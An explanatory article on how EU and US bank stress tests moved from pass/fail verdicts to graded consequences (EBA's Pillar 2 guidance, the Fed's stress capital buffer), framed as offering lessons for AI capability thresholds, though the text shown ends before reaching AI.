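# Pass/fail verdicts and graded results in bank stress tests, with lessons for AI thresholds

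## What does a bank stress test produce, and who acts on the result?

A bank stress test estimates how much a bank would lose in a severe recession and how much of its own capital it would have left afterwards. Supervisors in the United States and the European Union test their largest banks every year or two and publish the results bank by bank. Both have changed how they use the results. The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that coordinates the European test, set a pass mark in 2011 and 2014 but has published results without one since 2016. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, used to object to the capital plans of banks that fell short, but since 2020 it has set each bank a capital requirement whose size depends on its result. AI developers face related decisions about what to announce and what should follow when they test whether a model has reached a dangerous level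 of ability.

Published bank-by-bank results date from the spring of 2009, when US authorities tested the 19 largest banks during the financial crisis and told 10 of them to raise a combined $75 billion. Nine of the ten raised their share from private sources within the six months allowed, according to *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (Barr 2025), a speech by a Federal Reserve governor who was at the Treasury at the time of the test. Barr adds that the government's backing of the banks with public money played a big part in the test's success.

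### Capital and risk-weighted assets

A bank funds its loans and investments mostly with borrowed money, chiefly deposits, and partly with its shareholders' money, which is called capital. When a borrower defaults, the loss comes out of capital first, so a bank with more capital can lose more before its depositors and other creditors are at risk. The highest-quality capital is common equity tier 1 (CET1), which consists mainly of ordinary shares and profits the bank has kept instead of paying out.

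Regulators compare this capital with the bank's risk-weighted assets, which count each asset at a percentage that rises with its riskiness. For example, a bank with €100 billion of safe government bonds weighted at zero, €100 billion of mortgages at 50% and €100 billion of company loans at 100% has €300 billion of assets but only €150 billion of risk-weighted assets. If it has €15 billion of common equity, its CET1 ratio (CET1 divided by risk-weighted assets) is 10%, though the same equity is only 5% of its total assets. Gaps of about this size are normal. Tier 1 capital is CET1 plus a smaller amount of other loss-absorbing instruments. The Federal Reserve (2026) reported that at the end of 2025, the 32 banks in the latest US test had tier 1 capital equal to 14.2% of their risk-weighted assets but only 7.6% on a measure close to total assets.

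A recession can lower a bank's CET1 ratio in two ways. Losses reduce the capital in the numerator, and the risk-weighted assets in the denominator grow as borrowers weaken and their loans attract higher weights. Both effects appear in the EBA's *Results of 2014 EU-wide stress test* (2014), where the average ratio across 123 banking groups drops from 11.1% to 8.5% over three years. Credit losses lower the ratio by 4.4 percentage points, and growth in risk-weighted assets lowers it by another 1.1. Operating profits add back 3.2 points, and smaller items account for the remainder.

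### The adverse scenario and the post-stress ratio

Supervisors describe a severe hypothetical recession, called the adverse scenario, as a set of paths for unemployment, output, property prices, interest rates and share prices. They usually run a milder baseline scenario beside it. In the 2026 US test, unemployment rises by 5.5 points to 10%, house prices fall by 30%, commercial property prices by 39% and share prices by 58%. The Federal Reserve changes the scenario each year. From 2025 to 2026, the fall in output shrank from 7.8% to 4.6%, while the fall in commercial property prices grew from 30% to 39%. Some of this variation is deliberate, because the Fed makes the hypothetical recession deeper when the actual economy is doing well, so that banks do not look safest at the top of a boom. A bank's result can therefore change from year to year even if the bank itself has not changed.

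A stress test projects a path for each bank's CET1 ratio under the scenario, and the authority takes a single figure from that path, the post-stress ratio. The Federal Reserve uses the lowest value on the path, while the EBA uses the value at the end of the three-year horizon. In the 2026 US results, the aggregate ratio starts at 12.8%, falls to a low of 11.2% and recovers to 12.7% by early 2028, so the US convention gives a fall of 1.6 points and the European one would have given 0.1. The difference can be smaller. In the 2014 European test, every bank with a shortfall in the adverse scenario had its largest shortfall in the final year.

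A hurdle rate is a post-stress ratio below which the tester declares that a bank has failed or has a shortfall. In 2014, the EBA set its hurdle at 5.5% in the adverse scenario and 8% in the baseline.

### Whose models

In the EU the banks do most of the calculation. The EBA writes a common methodology, each bank runs the scenarios through its own models, and the bank's supervisor checks and challenges the figures. That supervisor is the European Central Bank (ECB) for large banks in the euro area and a national authority elsewhere. The EBA calls this a "constrained bottom-up" exercise. The constraints matter because a bank that estimates its own losses has an incentive to be lenient. In 2014 the methodology put caps and floors on the banks' projections and prescribed fixed losses for some risks. It also required each bank to assume a static balance sheet, in which it replaced every maturing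 loan with a similar one and could not count on hedging, selling assets or issuing shares during the slump. In the 2025 test, the EBA (2025) took part of the calculation away from the banks by centralising the projection of net interest income, the difference between what a bank earns on loans and what it pays on its funding. Banks' own models stay at the core of the 2027 test, according to Sofokleous10's *Τράπεζες* (2026), a Greek news report on the draft rules, though Cyprus Mail's *EBA unveils simplified EU-wide bank stress test for 2027* (2026) reports a 55% cut in the data that banks must supply.

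The Federal Reserve collects detailed data on banks' finances and risks, then uses its own models to compute losses, revenues and capital for all of them with the same equations. Barr sees the main benefit in an assessment that does not depend on the bank. The drawback, according to Feldberg and Metrick's *Stress Tests and Policy* (2019), is that a bank will always know its own business better than an outsider, especially where it has large and complicated trading portfolios, although supervisors know more about how banks compare and what risks they share. A European post-stress ratio therefore reflects more of the bank's own knowledge than an American one, and leaves more room for the bank's self-interest. US banks also make projections with their own models, and supervisors use those projections to judge how well each bank plans its capital.

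### Three separate choices

Once a stress test has produced a bank's post-stress capital ratio, someone has to decide what to publish, how the consequence for the bank should vary with the result, and who should apply that consequence. Public debate tends to reduce these three decisions to whether the test is "pass/fail". It is better to treat them separately, because a supervisor can change any one without changing the others.

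A tester can publish a verdict, the number behind it, the data behind that number, or any combination of these. Supervisors normally keep their findings about banks confidential, and Feldberg and Metrick call stress testing the rare exception. In 2014 the EBA published all three. It reported that 24 banks had fallen below the 5.5% hurdle, with a combined shortfall of €24.6 billion, and gave every bank's capital ratio. It also released up to 12,000 data points per bank (EBA 2014). Anyone who distrusted the 5.5% hurdle could therefore apply a different one.

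The verdict also had to be read alongside the extra material, because the test used banks' positions at the end of 2013 and did not count capital raised afterwards. By the time the results came out in October 2014, ten of the 24 banks with shortfalls had already covered them, and the remaining shortfall was €9.5 billion.

The consequence of a stress test result can jump at a threshold (a step) or grow as the result worsens (a slope). The European test of 2014 mixed the two. A bank just above the hurdle did not have to act, but one just below it had to write a capital plan within two weeks and had up to nine months to fill the gap, under the ECB's timetable as given in European Sources Online's *EBA publishes 2014 EU-wide stress test results*. The bank only had to make up its shortfall, though, so a near miss required little capital, whatever it did to the bank's reputation. The Federal Reserve's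 old regime was closer to a pure step. The Board reviewed large banks' capital plans each year in the Comprehensive Capital Analysis and Review (CCAR). It could object to a plan if projected capital fell below a regulatory minimum, and could then restrict the bank's payments to shareholders. A result slightly above the minimum did not give the Board that power.

The consequences of a stress test can be decided by an official who weighs the case or by a formula that leaves little room for judgment. The EBA has never decided them. It coordinates the EU-wide test, and the ECB and national authorities decide what each bank must do. Since 2016 they have done so through the supervisory review (SREP), the yearly assessment in which supervisors set bank-specific capital demands. The EBA's *2016 EU-wide stress test* (2016), a set of questions and answers, describes supervisors first discussing with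 the bank what its managers could credibly do to reduce the impact of the stress, then choosing a response, such as restricting dividends or issuing guidance to hold more capital, which lacks the legal force of a requirement. The same document allows supervisors to use internal benchmarks, so there may still be a threshold that isn't public.

The United States moved the other way, towards a formula. In 2020 the Federal Reserve dropped the quantitative objection and introduced the stress capital buffer, so that test results "directly factor into" each bank's capital requirement, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell puts it. The buffer equals the projected fall in the bank's CET1 ratio plus four quarters of planned dividends, and it is never less than 2.5% of risk-weighted assets. It is added to a 4.5% minimum that applies to every bank, and the largest banks face a further surcharge.

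| Test | What the tester publishes | How the consequence varies | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBA 2014 | Verdict against a hurdle, ratio, detailed data | Step at 5.5%; below it, the sum to raise grows with the gap | ECB and national supervisors, against a common line |
| EBA 2016 | Ratio and detailed data, no verdict | No published line; differs from bank to bank | ECB and national supervisors, by judgement |
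| Federal Reserve 2019 | Ratio, and whether the Board objects to the plan | Step at the regulatory minimum (4.5% for CET1) | The Board, plan by plan |
| Federal Reserve 2020 | Ratio, and the buffer that results | Slope, with a floor at 2.5% | A formula |

The row for 2019 is slightly simplified. The Board had also been able to object on qualitative grounds if it judged a bank's planning or risk management poor, but it was phasing out that power in 2019.

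The Federal Reserve is still changing how test results affect capital requirements. In February 2026 it froze all buffers until 2027 while it reviewed comments on its models, so the June 2026 test produced a published ratio for every bank but no new requirements. *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the Board voted 6–1 on 30 September to average results over two years. Worse results will still lead to larger buffers, but each year's result will count for less. Barr would go further and permanently end the link between test results and requirements, while still publishing each bank's results.

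Others may report a verdict even when the tester doesn't issue one. The Asian Banker covered the June 2026 results under the headline *All 32 US banks pass Fed stress test as higher rate assumptions*, six years after the Federal Reserve stopped objecting to banks' capital plans on quantitative grounds. In Europe, the EBA's *2025 EU-wide stress test results* has no pass mark but compares each bank with the requirement set by its own supervisor. In the adverse scenario, all the banks stayed above their CET1 requirement, but one breached its requirement for the leverage ratio, which ignores risk weights.

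### Three invented banks

Suppose banks A, B and C each have €100 billion of risk-weighted assets throughout the test and start with a CET1 ratio of 10%. In the adverse scenario, A's ratio falls to 5.4%, B's to 5.6% and C's to 9.0%. Each ratio stays there until the end of the horizon, so the American and European conventions give the same figure for each bank.

With a hurdle of 5.5%, A fails and B and C pass, but A and B are only 0.2 points apart, while B and C are 3.4 points apart. The EBA noted that in the 2014 test a number of banks, like B, ended up above the hurdle but close to it, while 56% of the sample stayed above 8%. A's shortfall is 0.1% of its risk-weighted assets, or €100 million, which is small compared with the €4.6 billion it lost in the scenario.

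Under the Federal Reserve's 2019 regime, the same three banks would all clear the 4.5% minimum, if dividends are ignored. Bank A goes from fail to pass because the minimum is one percentage point lower. Under European practice since 2016, the public sees the ratios of 5.4%, 5.6% and 9.0%, and each bank then discusses its result with its supervisor. The ratio influences the outcome of that discussion but does not determine it.

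The US formula of 2020 treats A and B almost alike. If none of the three banks plans a dividend, A's buffer is 4.6% and B's is 4.4%, so their requirements differ by 0.2 points, just as their results do. C lost only 1.0 point, so the floor applies and its buffer is 2.5%, the same as if it had lost 2.4 points.

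## Why did the European Banking Authority stop naming passes and fails after 2014?

The EBA set hurdles in 2011 and 2014 to find banks that were short of capital and have them raise it quickly. By 2016 large European banks held much more capital, and the EBA judged that supervisors would get more from the results by working through them with each bank in the yearly supervisory review. Banks that do badly still face demands, mostly non-binding guidance to hold more capital (Pillar 2 guidance).

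### The hurdle of 2011

The 2011 test took place during the euro area's sovereign debt crisis, when investors doubted both governments and the banks that held their bonds. It tested 91 banks against a two-year recession, with a hurdle of 5% for the ratio of Core Tier 1, a measure of high-quality capital that CET1 later replaced. In a follow-up report, the EBA (2012) said the average ratio fell from 8.9% to 7.7% among the 90 banks that published their results. The German bank Helaba did not publish, and it later converted €1.92 billion of other capital into a form that met the EBA's definition.

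Eight banks ended below 5%, with a combined shortfall of €2.5 billion. Counting only the capital that banks held at the end of 2010, the EBA (2011) found 20 banks below the hurdle and a shortfall of €26.8 billion. But it let banks count capital they raised by the end of April 2011, and between January and April they raised about €50 billion, net of repayments. In presenting the results, the EBA described this window as a strong incentive for banks to act before they could fail the test. Banks would probably have raised some of that money anyway, because investors were already pressing weak banks to strengthen themselves. Still, the hurdle seems to have had most of its effect before any bank failed.

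The EBA could not give orders to the eight banks, so it issued a formal recommendation to their national supervisors. Each bank had three months to present a plan for getting back to 5% and until the end of 2011 to carry it out, with some flexibility if market conditions made that difficult. The recommendation also covered banks that had passed. Sixteen had finished between 5% and 6%, and supervisors had to make any bank close to the 5% line strengthen its capital within nine months if it also held a lot of debt from governments in trouble.

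By April 2012 the EBA was broadly satisfied, though few of the eight banks would survive in their old form. All five Spanish banks were merging with competitors or being absorbed by them. The two Greek banks were restructuring under Greece's rescue programme, which set tougher capital targets than the stress test had. Austria's Volksbanken group had sold its international business to Russia's Sberbank and was reorganising, with the Austrian state as its second-largest shareholder.

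The 5% hurdle did not last the year. As the debt crisis worsened, the EBA reviewed the actual capital of 71 banks, with no hypothetical recession, and marked their government bonds down to market prices. In December 2011 it recommended that they all reach 9% by the following June. A bank that had passed in July with 6% after two years of hypothetical losses could therefore fall short of 9% in December on its current balance sheet.

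### The hurdles of 2014

For the 2014 test, the EBA raised the adverse hurdle to 5.5%, moved to the CET1 ratio and lengthened the recession to three years. It also tied the test to an asset quality review, in which supervisors checked whether banks had valued their loans and other assets correctly. The review mattered to the ECB because it would take over supervision of the euro area's largest banks in November 2014 and wanted to find their problems first.

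Much of what the public took for a stress test result came from that review. The ECB's *Aggregate Report on the Comprehensive Assessment* (2014) breaks the €24.6 billion shortfall into parts. The stress test alone, using the banks' original accounts, produced a shortfall of €11.2 billion. Correcting the accounts raised it to €21.9 billion, and using the corrected loan data in the projections added the final €2.7 billion. More than half of the shortfall therefore reflected mistakes or optimism in how banks had valued what they already owned. Sixteen of the banks that fell short also missed the 8% hurdle in the baseline scenario, which was the official economic forecast, and 15 of them had started the test below 8%.

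The EBA and the ECB also reported different numbers of failures, with 24 banks showing a shortfall in the EBA's count and 25 in the ECB's. The EBA left out Liberbank, a Spanish bank, because its CET1 ratio finished at 8.5% in the baseline scenario and 5.6% in the adverse one, which cleared both of the EBA's hurdles. The ECB included Liberbank because it also applied the 8% minimum to the asset review, after which the bank's ratio had dropped to 7.8%.

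The ECB gave banks with a capital shortfall six months to fill it if it came from the asset review or the baseline scenario, and nine months if it appeared only in the adverse scenario. It also decided to use the result as a floor for the capital it required from those banks in that year's supervisory review.

The ECB could not treat all the banks with shortfalls alike. Eurobank and National Bank of Greece accounted for €2.7 billion of the €9.5 billion that banks still had to find, but the test left out both banks' restructuring plans, and once the ECB considered those plans, their shortfall practically disappeared. Dexia, which was being wound down under a state guarantee, did not have to raise anything. Two Slovenian banks expected to cover their small gaps out of profits. These five banks made up about a third of the remaining shortfall. BBC News made none of these distinctions in its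 headline, *Twenty-four European banks fail EBA 'stress test'*.

### Why the EBA dropped the hurdle in 2016

When the EBA launched the new test in February 2016, it announced that there would be no single capital threshold (EBA, 2016). It had no results yet and published them five months later, so it did not drop the threshold to spare a bank that had just failed. Supervisors would, however, already have had a fair idea which banks were weak.

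The EBA's main argument was that the emergency had passed. According to its published answers to common questions, the earlier tests were meant to identify shortfalls and force immediate recapitalisation. After five years in which banks had kept raising capital, the average CET1 ratio was above 13%, and the EBA thought this "capital now" approach had become less relevant. The 2016 results support the claim about averages. The 51 banks in the sample started with an average ratio of 13.2%, which the EBA (2016) put at two points higher than the 2014 sample and four points higher than the 2011 one. In the adverse scenario, their average ratio fell by 3.8 points, a larger drop than in 2014, but still finished at 9.4%.

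An average is a poor guide to the weakest banks, though, which are the ones a hurdle is meant to identify. If very few banks were likely to fail, the EBA could easily have kept the hurdle and reported that nearly all had passed. Higher capital explains why the EBA no longer needed a mass recapitalisation, but not, by itself, why it preferred to publish no hurdle.

The better explanation is the EBA's own, that it left out the threshold so supervisors could fit the results into each bank's review. Supervisors set different capital requirements for different banks, because some have riskier businesses or weaker management than others. A single hurdle of 5.5% ignores those differences. A bank with a requirement of 7% could clear the hurdle and still fall short of its own requirement, while a bank with a lower requirement could finish at the same ratio without any problem. The EBA also moved publication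 from late October to the end of July, so that the results would arrive in time for that year's decisions.

The review had also used stress test results in 2014. But that year the public pass/fail threshold came first, and the ECB had to work around it for banks such as Dexia. In 2016 each supervisor could consider a bank's circumstances before anyone had labelled the bank a failure, even if the supervisor measured it against an internal benchmark.

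The EBA also argued that outsiders did not need a verdict, because investors could use the published capital ratios to make their own assessments. It backed this up by releasing over 16,000 figures per bank, about a third more than in 2014.

### How Pillar 2 guidance works

Without the hurdle, supervisors needed a way to respond to a bad result that was not an emergency. In July 2016, four weeks before publishing the stress test results, the EBA (2016) explained how supervisors could use "capital guidance" for this purpose. This guidance soon became known as Pillar 2 guidance.

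The capital demands on an EU bank come in layers. The lowest, Pillar 1, is the same 4.5% minimum that US banks face. The next is the Pillar 2 requirement, which a supervisor sets for each bank to cover risks that the general minimum misses. Above that is the combined buffer, a set of several buffers that a bank can run down in bad times, though its dividends are then limited. Pillar 2 guidance is the top layer.

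An example shows how a stress test result turns into guidance. Suppose a bank has the 4.5% minimum, a Pillar 2 requirement of 1.5% and a buffer of 2.5%, totaling 8.5%, and the test projects that its CET1 ratio will fall by 4.5 points.

The supervisor discusses that figure with the bank and can give credit for realistic management actions that the static balance sheet assumption rules out, and for changes the bank had already planned. If the supervisor accepts actions worth 0.8 points, the net fall is 3.7 points.

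Next, the supervisor checks whether the bank would still meet its requirements after the fall. A bank can use its buffer in a recession, but it should stay above the sum of the minimum and the Pillar 2 requirement, which is 6.0% here. To lose 3.7 points and end at 6.0%, it has to start at 9.7%. It must already hold 8.5% under the existing layers, so guidance of 1.2% would cover the rest. Real cases involve more judgement than this arithmetic, and the ECB now starts from a set of bands based on the size of the fall.

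Besides issuing guidance or restricting dividends, supervisors can ask a bank to change its capital plan or strategy, or use what they learned during the test to assess its risk management. If the test reveals an imminent danger to the bank's solvency, they can raise its binding Pillar 2 requirement. When they issue guidance, they monitor whether the bank includes it in its planning.

The main legal difference between guidance and a requirement is how each affects a bank's payouts. When a bank's capital drops into the buffer layer, EU law automatically caps what it can pay in dividends, bonuses and the coupons on some of its bonds. This cap, called the maximum distributable amount, tightens as the bank uses up more of its buffer. For the bank in the example, the cap begins to apply at 8.5%. If its ratio were 9.2%, it would be half a point short of its guidance but could still pay its normal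 dividend, because supervisors do not count guidance when they calculate the cap.

The EBA's chair, Andrea Enria, said at the time that investors needed clarity about how supervisors' demands could affect payments to them. There is also a practical case for keeping guidance out of the calculation, because the stress test projects losses that have not happened and leaves out most of what a bank would do in response. An automatic cap based on those losses would punish shareholders and bondholders for a hypothetical event. It would also discourage banks from using the extra capital in an actual recession, when the EBA expected supervisors might agree to let them fall below their guidance.

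The EBA still expected banks to meet their guidance in normal circumstances, and supervisors had other powers to use against a bank that refused. In 2019 the EU wrote guidance into its main banking law, the Capital Requirements Directive. Under the revised directive, a bank that meets its requirements but misses its guidance still does not trigger the payout cap, but the supervisor can impose a binding requirement if the bank repeatedly fails to follow its guidance.

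The public sees only parts of this process. The EBA publishes each bank's projected ratios and the data behind them, and since 2020 the ECB has published the Pillar 2 requirements of the banks it supervises. The ECB publishes its guidance only as averages across banks, and it does not say how much credit it gave a particular bank for management actions. An investor can see that the bank in the example lost 4.5 points in the test, but not that its supervisor treated the loss as 3.7 points or asked for an extra 1.2% of capital.

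### The complaint that the results were harder to read

Some observers objected before the results came out. GlobalCapital's *Stress tests are too relaxed* (2016), a comment piece in a financial trade publication, argued that the results would be much harder to understand without a threshold. It added that investors could not easily relate the results to the supervisory review, because the ECB had not yet put numbers on its new guidance. The piece also quoted the chief executive of the Italian bank UniCredit as saying he expected "nothing in particular" from the test.

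The EBA had tried to address part of this problem. Viola (2016), in *EBA clarifies use of 2016 EU-wide stress test results*, a note from the research arm of the Spanish bank BBVA, interpreted the July explanation as an attempt to manage the expectations of banks and investors, since the test had no pass mark. The EBA's *Information update on the 2016 EU-wide stress test* (2016) stated this purpose openly but added that the document did not limit supervisors' powers. Investors therefore learned what kind of response to expect but could not work out its size for a given bank.

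Otherwise, the EBA relied on its argument that published ratios would let people judge for themselves. Some did so using the old 5.5% hurdle. The consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2016) applied it to the 2016 results and reported that one bank, Italy's Monte dei Paschi di Siena, had failed, compared with 25 in 2014. This partly supports the EBA's argument, because anyone could work out a verdict in minutes. But supervisors' decisions no longer depended on the hurdle, and a bank that passed it could still receive a large amount of capital guidance. Outsiders could use the data to compare how banks would cope with a recession, but not to learn what supervisors would do next, which was GlobalCapital's complaint.

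Alvarez & Marsal also thought attitudes towards raising capital had softened. It estimated that banks issued about €5 billion of common equity during 2016, against €50 billion ahead of the 2014 results. A hurdle with a deadline probably does push banks to issue shares sooner, as the 2011 window suggests. But this comparison is weak evidence for that, because the 2016 sample had fewer than half as many banks and they started with more capital. GlobalCapital pointed out that the 2016 sample contained no Greek or Portuguese banks and, by its count, only one bank that had failed the 2014 test in full, so many of the banks most likely to need new shares were not taking part.

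### From 2018 to the draft rules for 2027

The EBA kept the 2016 format in 2018, 2021, 2023 and 2025. It postponed the 2020 test to 2021 when the Covid-19 pandemic began. The table gives the EBA's aggregate figures for the adverse scenario. Samples, scenarios and definitions of capital changed between tests, so small differences between the rows mean little.

| Test | Banks with published results | Average fall in ratio | Average ratio at the end | Common hurdle |
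|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 90 | 1.2 points | 7.7% (Core Tier 1) | 5% |
| 2014 | 123 | 2.6 points | 8.5% | 5.5%, and 8% in the baseline |
| 2016 | 51 | 3.8 points | 9.4% | None |
| 2018 | 48 | 4.0 points | 10.1% | None |
| 2021 | 50 | 4.9 points | 10.2% | None |
| 2023 | 70 | 4.6 points | 10.4% | None |
| 2025 | 64 | 3.7 points | 12.1% | None |

Every test since 2016 has produced a larger average fall in capital than either of the tests with a hurdle, but banks have finished with more capital because they started with more. The EBA's original reason for dropping the hurdle has held up well for the average bank. An average of 12.1% is so far above the old 5.5% hurdle that a pass or fail would give little information about most of the banks tested.

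The EBA's 2025 results did report that 17 of the 64 banks would face limits on their payouts in at least one year of the adverse scenario. The threshold for these limits depends on each bank's own requirements and buffers, so two banks with the same post-stress ratio can fall on opposite sides of it. In one respect this threshold is more useful to an investor than the 5.5% hurdle, because falling below it would legally restrict a bank's payouts if the projected losses occurred. The count is still a projection under the test's static assumptions, and it leaves out Pillar 2 guidance, which does not affect payout limits. A bank could avoid those limits in every year of the scenario and its supervisor could still ask for more capital.

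The EBA's draft method for the 2027 test, published in June 2026, seems to continue without a common hurdle, since Cyprus Mail does not list its return among the changes. According to the newspaper, the draft covers 63 banks, 47 of them in the euro area, and the main changes are the reduction in data mentioned earlier and the addition of climate risk. Banks will estimate losses from the shift to a low-carbon economy and from physical damage such as floods, but in a separate module that does not affect the main results.

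Guidance also looks likely to stay. In a review of EU capital rules in the same month, the EBA proposed keeping Pillar 2 requirements and Pillar 2 guidance while making their separate roles clearer, Cyprus Mail reported. It did suggest abolishing the guidance that supervisors can issue on the leverage ratio. EU lawmakers would have to adopt any of these recommendations that require a change in the law.

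## How did the Federal Reserve replace its objections with a capital buffer?

The stress capital buffer replaced only one of the Federal Reserve's two grounds for objecting to a bank's capital plan. In 2020 it replaced the quantitative objection, which applied when a bank's projected capital fell below a minimum. The Board separately ended the qualitative objection, which applied to poor planning or risk management. It narrowed that objection in 2017, began phasing it out in 2019 and deleted it from the rules in January 2021. The two changes are easy to confuse because both objections came out of the same yearly review and carried the same penalty.

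### Two grounds, one penalty

That review, CCAR, first took place in early 2011. A rule the Board adopted that November required every bank holding company (a company that owns one or more banks) with at least $50 billion of assets to submit a capital plan each year. According to the Federal Reserve's *Comprehensive Capital Analysis and Review 2013* (2013), the plan had to describe how the bank judged its need for capital and list every dividend, share issue and buyback it intended over nine quarters. A buyback, in which a bank purchases its own shares, takes capital out of the bank just as a dividend does. Many banks kept paying out capital well into the 2008 crisis, and the Federal Reserve's *CCAR 2014* (2014) presents the review partly as a way to counter the pressure on banks to look strong by doing so.

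For the quantitative half of the review, the Fed ran its own models, deducted the bank's planned payouts, and checked that each capital ratio stayed above its minimum in every quarter. For the qualitative half, supervisors examined how the bank had arrived at its plan. According to the Federal Reserve's *Amendments to the Capital Plan Rule* (2019), the Fed could object if the bank had serious unresolved supervisory problems, if the assumptions or methods behind its plan were unreasonable, or if its planning process or payouts were otherwise unsafe or unlawful.

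An objection on either ground barred the bank from paying dividends or buying back shares unless the Fed gave written permission. A bank with plenty of capital could therefore need that permission to pay a dividend because supervisors thought its risk models were weak. The Board also announced its decision and the reasons for it.

### The record from 2012 to 2019

The Board could object to a bank on both grounds. The table lists a bank under the quantitative ground whenever its projected capital fell below a minimum. The table omits conditional approvals, which let a bank make its payouts while it fixed a weakness.

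| Year | Banks reviewed | Quantitative ground | Qualitative ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 19 | Ally Financial, Citigroup, MetLife, SunTrust | None |
| 2013 | 18 | Ally Financial | BB&T |
| 2014 | 30 | Zions | Citigroup, HSBC, RBS Citizens, Santander |
| 2015 | 31 | None | Deutsche Bank, Santander |
| 2016 | 33 | None | Deutsche Bank, Santander |
| 2017 | 34 | None | None |
| 2018 | 35 | None | Deutsche Bank |
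| 2019 | 18 | None | None |

Ten of the 16 objections were qualitative, all of them from 2013 onwards. Four of the six quantitative objections came in 2012, and the last was to Zions in 2014. The Federal Reserve (2014) attributed that year's other four objections to qualitative concerns.

The Fed could reject a bank's capital plan on qualitative grounds even when the bank held plenty of capital, as it did with BB&T in 2013. A week earlier, the stress test had shown BB&T to be the best-capitalised traditional bank even after the hypothetical losses, according to Fox Business' *Fed Capital Plan Roundup*. Anyone who took "failed the stress test" to mean that BB&T would run out of capital in a recession would have been wrong.

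Eight of the ten qualitative objections went to the American subsidiaries of foreign banks. Santander and Deutsche Bank, the two that Auto Remarketing's *4 Leading Auto Finance Companies Among 28 Firms to Pass* named in 2015, received six of those eight between 2014 and 2018. This concentration mattered when the Board later decided which banks it could safely release from the qualitative review.

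### Why so few banks failed on the numbers

In 2012 a bank could cut its planned payouts only after the Fed had objected. From 2013 the Fed showed each bank its preliminary estimate before deciding whether to object, and gave the bank a short time to submit a plan with smaller payouts.

For example, suppose a bank starts with a CET1 ratio of 9.0%, loses 3.0 points in the scenario and plans payouts worth another 1.8 points. It ends at 4.2%, below the 4.5% minimum that applied from 2015. (Until then the minimum was 5% on a similar measure called tier 1 common.) The Fed tells the bank its estimate privately. The bank cuts its planned payouts to 1.4 points, ends at 4.6% and receives no objection.

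The public could still see which banks had needed a second try, because the Fed published each bank's lowest ratios under both the original and adjusted plans. But headlines reported the objections, which did not include banks that had cut their planned payouts in time. Daniel Tarullo, the governor who led the Fed's work on bank regulation after the crisis, pointed out that the second chance did not lower the amount of capital a bank needed after stress. The bank met the requirement by giving up part of its planned payout.

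A bank could not pass by cutting dividends if its losses alone took it below the minimum. In 2013 the Fed projected that Ally Financial's tier 1 common ratio would fall from 7.3% to 1.5%, using standard assumptions about payouts. No realistic cut in dividends could have lifted it to the required 5%. Ally disputed the analysis and asked to see more of the Fed's assumptions, which the Fed kept partly secret so that banks could not tailor their balance sheets to the model.

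The near absence of quantitative failures after 2013 is therefore weak evidence about whether the test constrained banks. In his speech *Departing Thoughts*, Tarullo (2017) said that banks in the test had generally found it to be their binding capital constraint, the one that required them to hold the most capital. They adjusted their payouts to it, mostly before anyone could announce a failure. Higher capital also helped banks pass. The CET1 ratio of the banks in the 2019 review rose from 4.9% at the start of 2009 to 12.2% at the end of 2019 (Federal Reserve, 2020).

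### The end of the qualitative objection

The Board had created the qualitative objection because the crisis showed how poorly some large banks understood their own risks. Tarullo recalled being "stunned" in his first months at the Fed to learn that many of them could not add up, in a reasonable time, what a single trading partner owed them across their businesses. Some could not readily say where their collateral was or what it was worth. The Fed meant the threat of a public rejection to make senior managers fix such problems, and Tarullo thought it had worked.

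His first reason for phasing it out was that success. The largest banks still fell short of some expectations, but with a few exceptions supervisors were now finding less fundamental faults. He also thought that the yearly deadline distorted supervision. Because a weakness in capital planning could stop a bank's dividend, banks and sometimes supervisors gave it more attention than other problems that examiners raised during the year. Banks also disliked the penalty because it was very public and they could not tell when a supervisor's concern would become an objection.

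Tarullo wanted to keep a strong link between the test and capital. In the same speech he opposed proposals to stop using the test to limit payouts, because everyone would then take the test less seriously.

The Federal Reserve's *Amendments to the Capital Plan and Stress Test Rules* (2017) had already exempted simpler banks from the qualitative objection. The exemption covered bank holding companies with between $50 billion and $250 billion of assets, provided they had less than $75 billion of assets outside banking and were not among the eight US banks that regulators class as globally systemically important (G-SIBs) because their failure would damage the whole financial system. Banks had complained that the review made these simpler firms produce as many documents, and models as sophisticated, as the largest banks. The Board could still object to the exempted firms' capital plans on quantitative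 grounds.

In November 2018 Randal Quarles, then the Board's vice chair for supervision, proposed doing the same for the rest. He said in *A new chapter in stress testing* (Quarles, 2018) that examiners would keep assessing capital planning all year and would rate each bank on it. A bank with poor practices would receive formal criticisms and could face a downgrade or an enforcement action, but it would no longer face a yearly announcement.

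The Board adopted the change in March 2019 by four votes to one, with Governor Lael Brainard dissenting, according to regreport.info's *For 13 big financial firms, Fed won't use 'qualitative objection'* (2019). The rule ended the qualitative objection for any bank that had been through the review for four years in a row and had not received one in the fourth. Thirteen of the 18 banks in the 2019 review qualified immediately. The other five all had foreign parents, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed to Phase Out 'Qualitative Objection' Component of CCAR Process* (2019).

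Timing was part of the reason. The Fed had required many foreign banks to put their American businesses under a new holding company by July 2016, and those companies filed their first capital plans in 2017. The Board started the four-year count with the new company, even if one of its subsidiaries had taken part in earlier years. These companies therefore stayed under review until 2020, and longer if they failed that year.

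Some commenters wanted the Board to drop the objection. They argued that capital planning was a matter for ordinary supervision, and that an unexpected public rejection could set off a market reaction that harmed the bank. Two commenters wanted to keep it, one of them because it encouraged banks to use honest data in their own stress tests. The Board answered that banks had improved and that it could now judge them through a new rating system for large firms. It cited its 2018 assessment, which found most banks at or near the standard it expected, though it had still used the objection in that assessment to reject Deutsche Bank's plan.

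By the end of 2020, every remaining bank had passed the required number of reviews. The Board removed the objection from the rule in January 2021, according to a footnote in the Federal Reserve's *Amendments to Capital Planning and Stress Testing Requirements*. Supervisors do not publish the ratings of banks' planning that replaced it, but the Federal Reserve does publish the capital buffer that replaced its verdict on each bank's capital.

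### How the buffer adds up

The Federal Reserve's *Regulations Q, Y, and YY* (2020) created the buffer to replace a flat requirement. Since the crisis, every large bank had needed a 4.5% CET1 minimum plus a fixed 2.5% buffer, whatever its stress test result. The stress test had been a separate capital requirement with its own assumptions. The Board merged the two by using the test to set the buffer, which is the projected fall in the CET1 ratio plus four quarters of planned dividends, or 2.5% if that is higher.

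Suppose a bank's CET1 ratio starts at 12.0% and falls to 9.2% at the worst point of the scenario, and the bank plans dividends worth 0.6% of its risk-weighted assets. The fall is 2.8 points, so its SCB is 2.8 + 0.6 = 3.4%. With the 4.5% minimum, the bank needs a CET1 ratio of 7.9% to avoid limits on its payouts.

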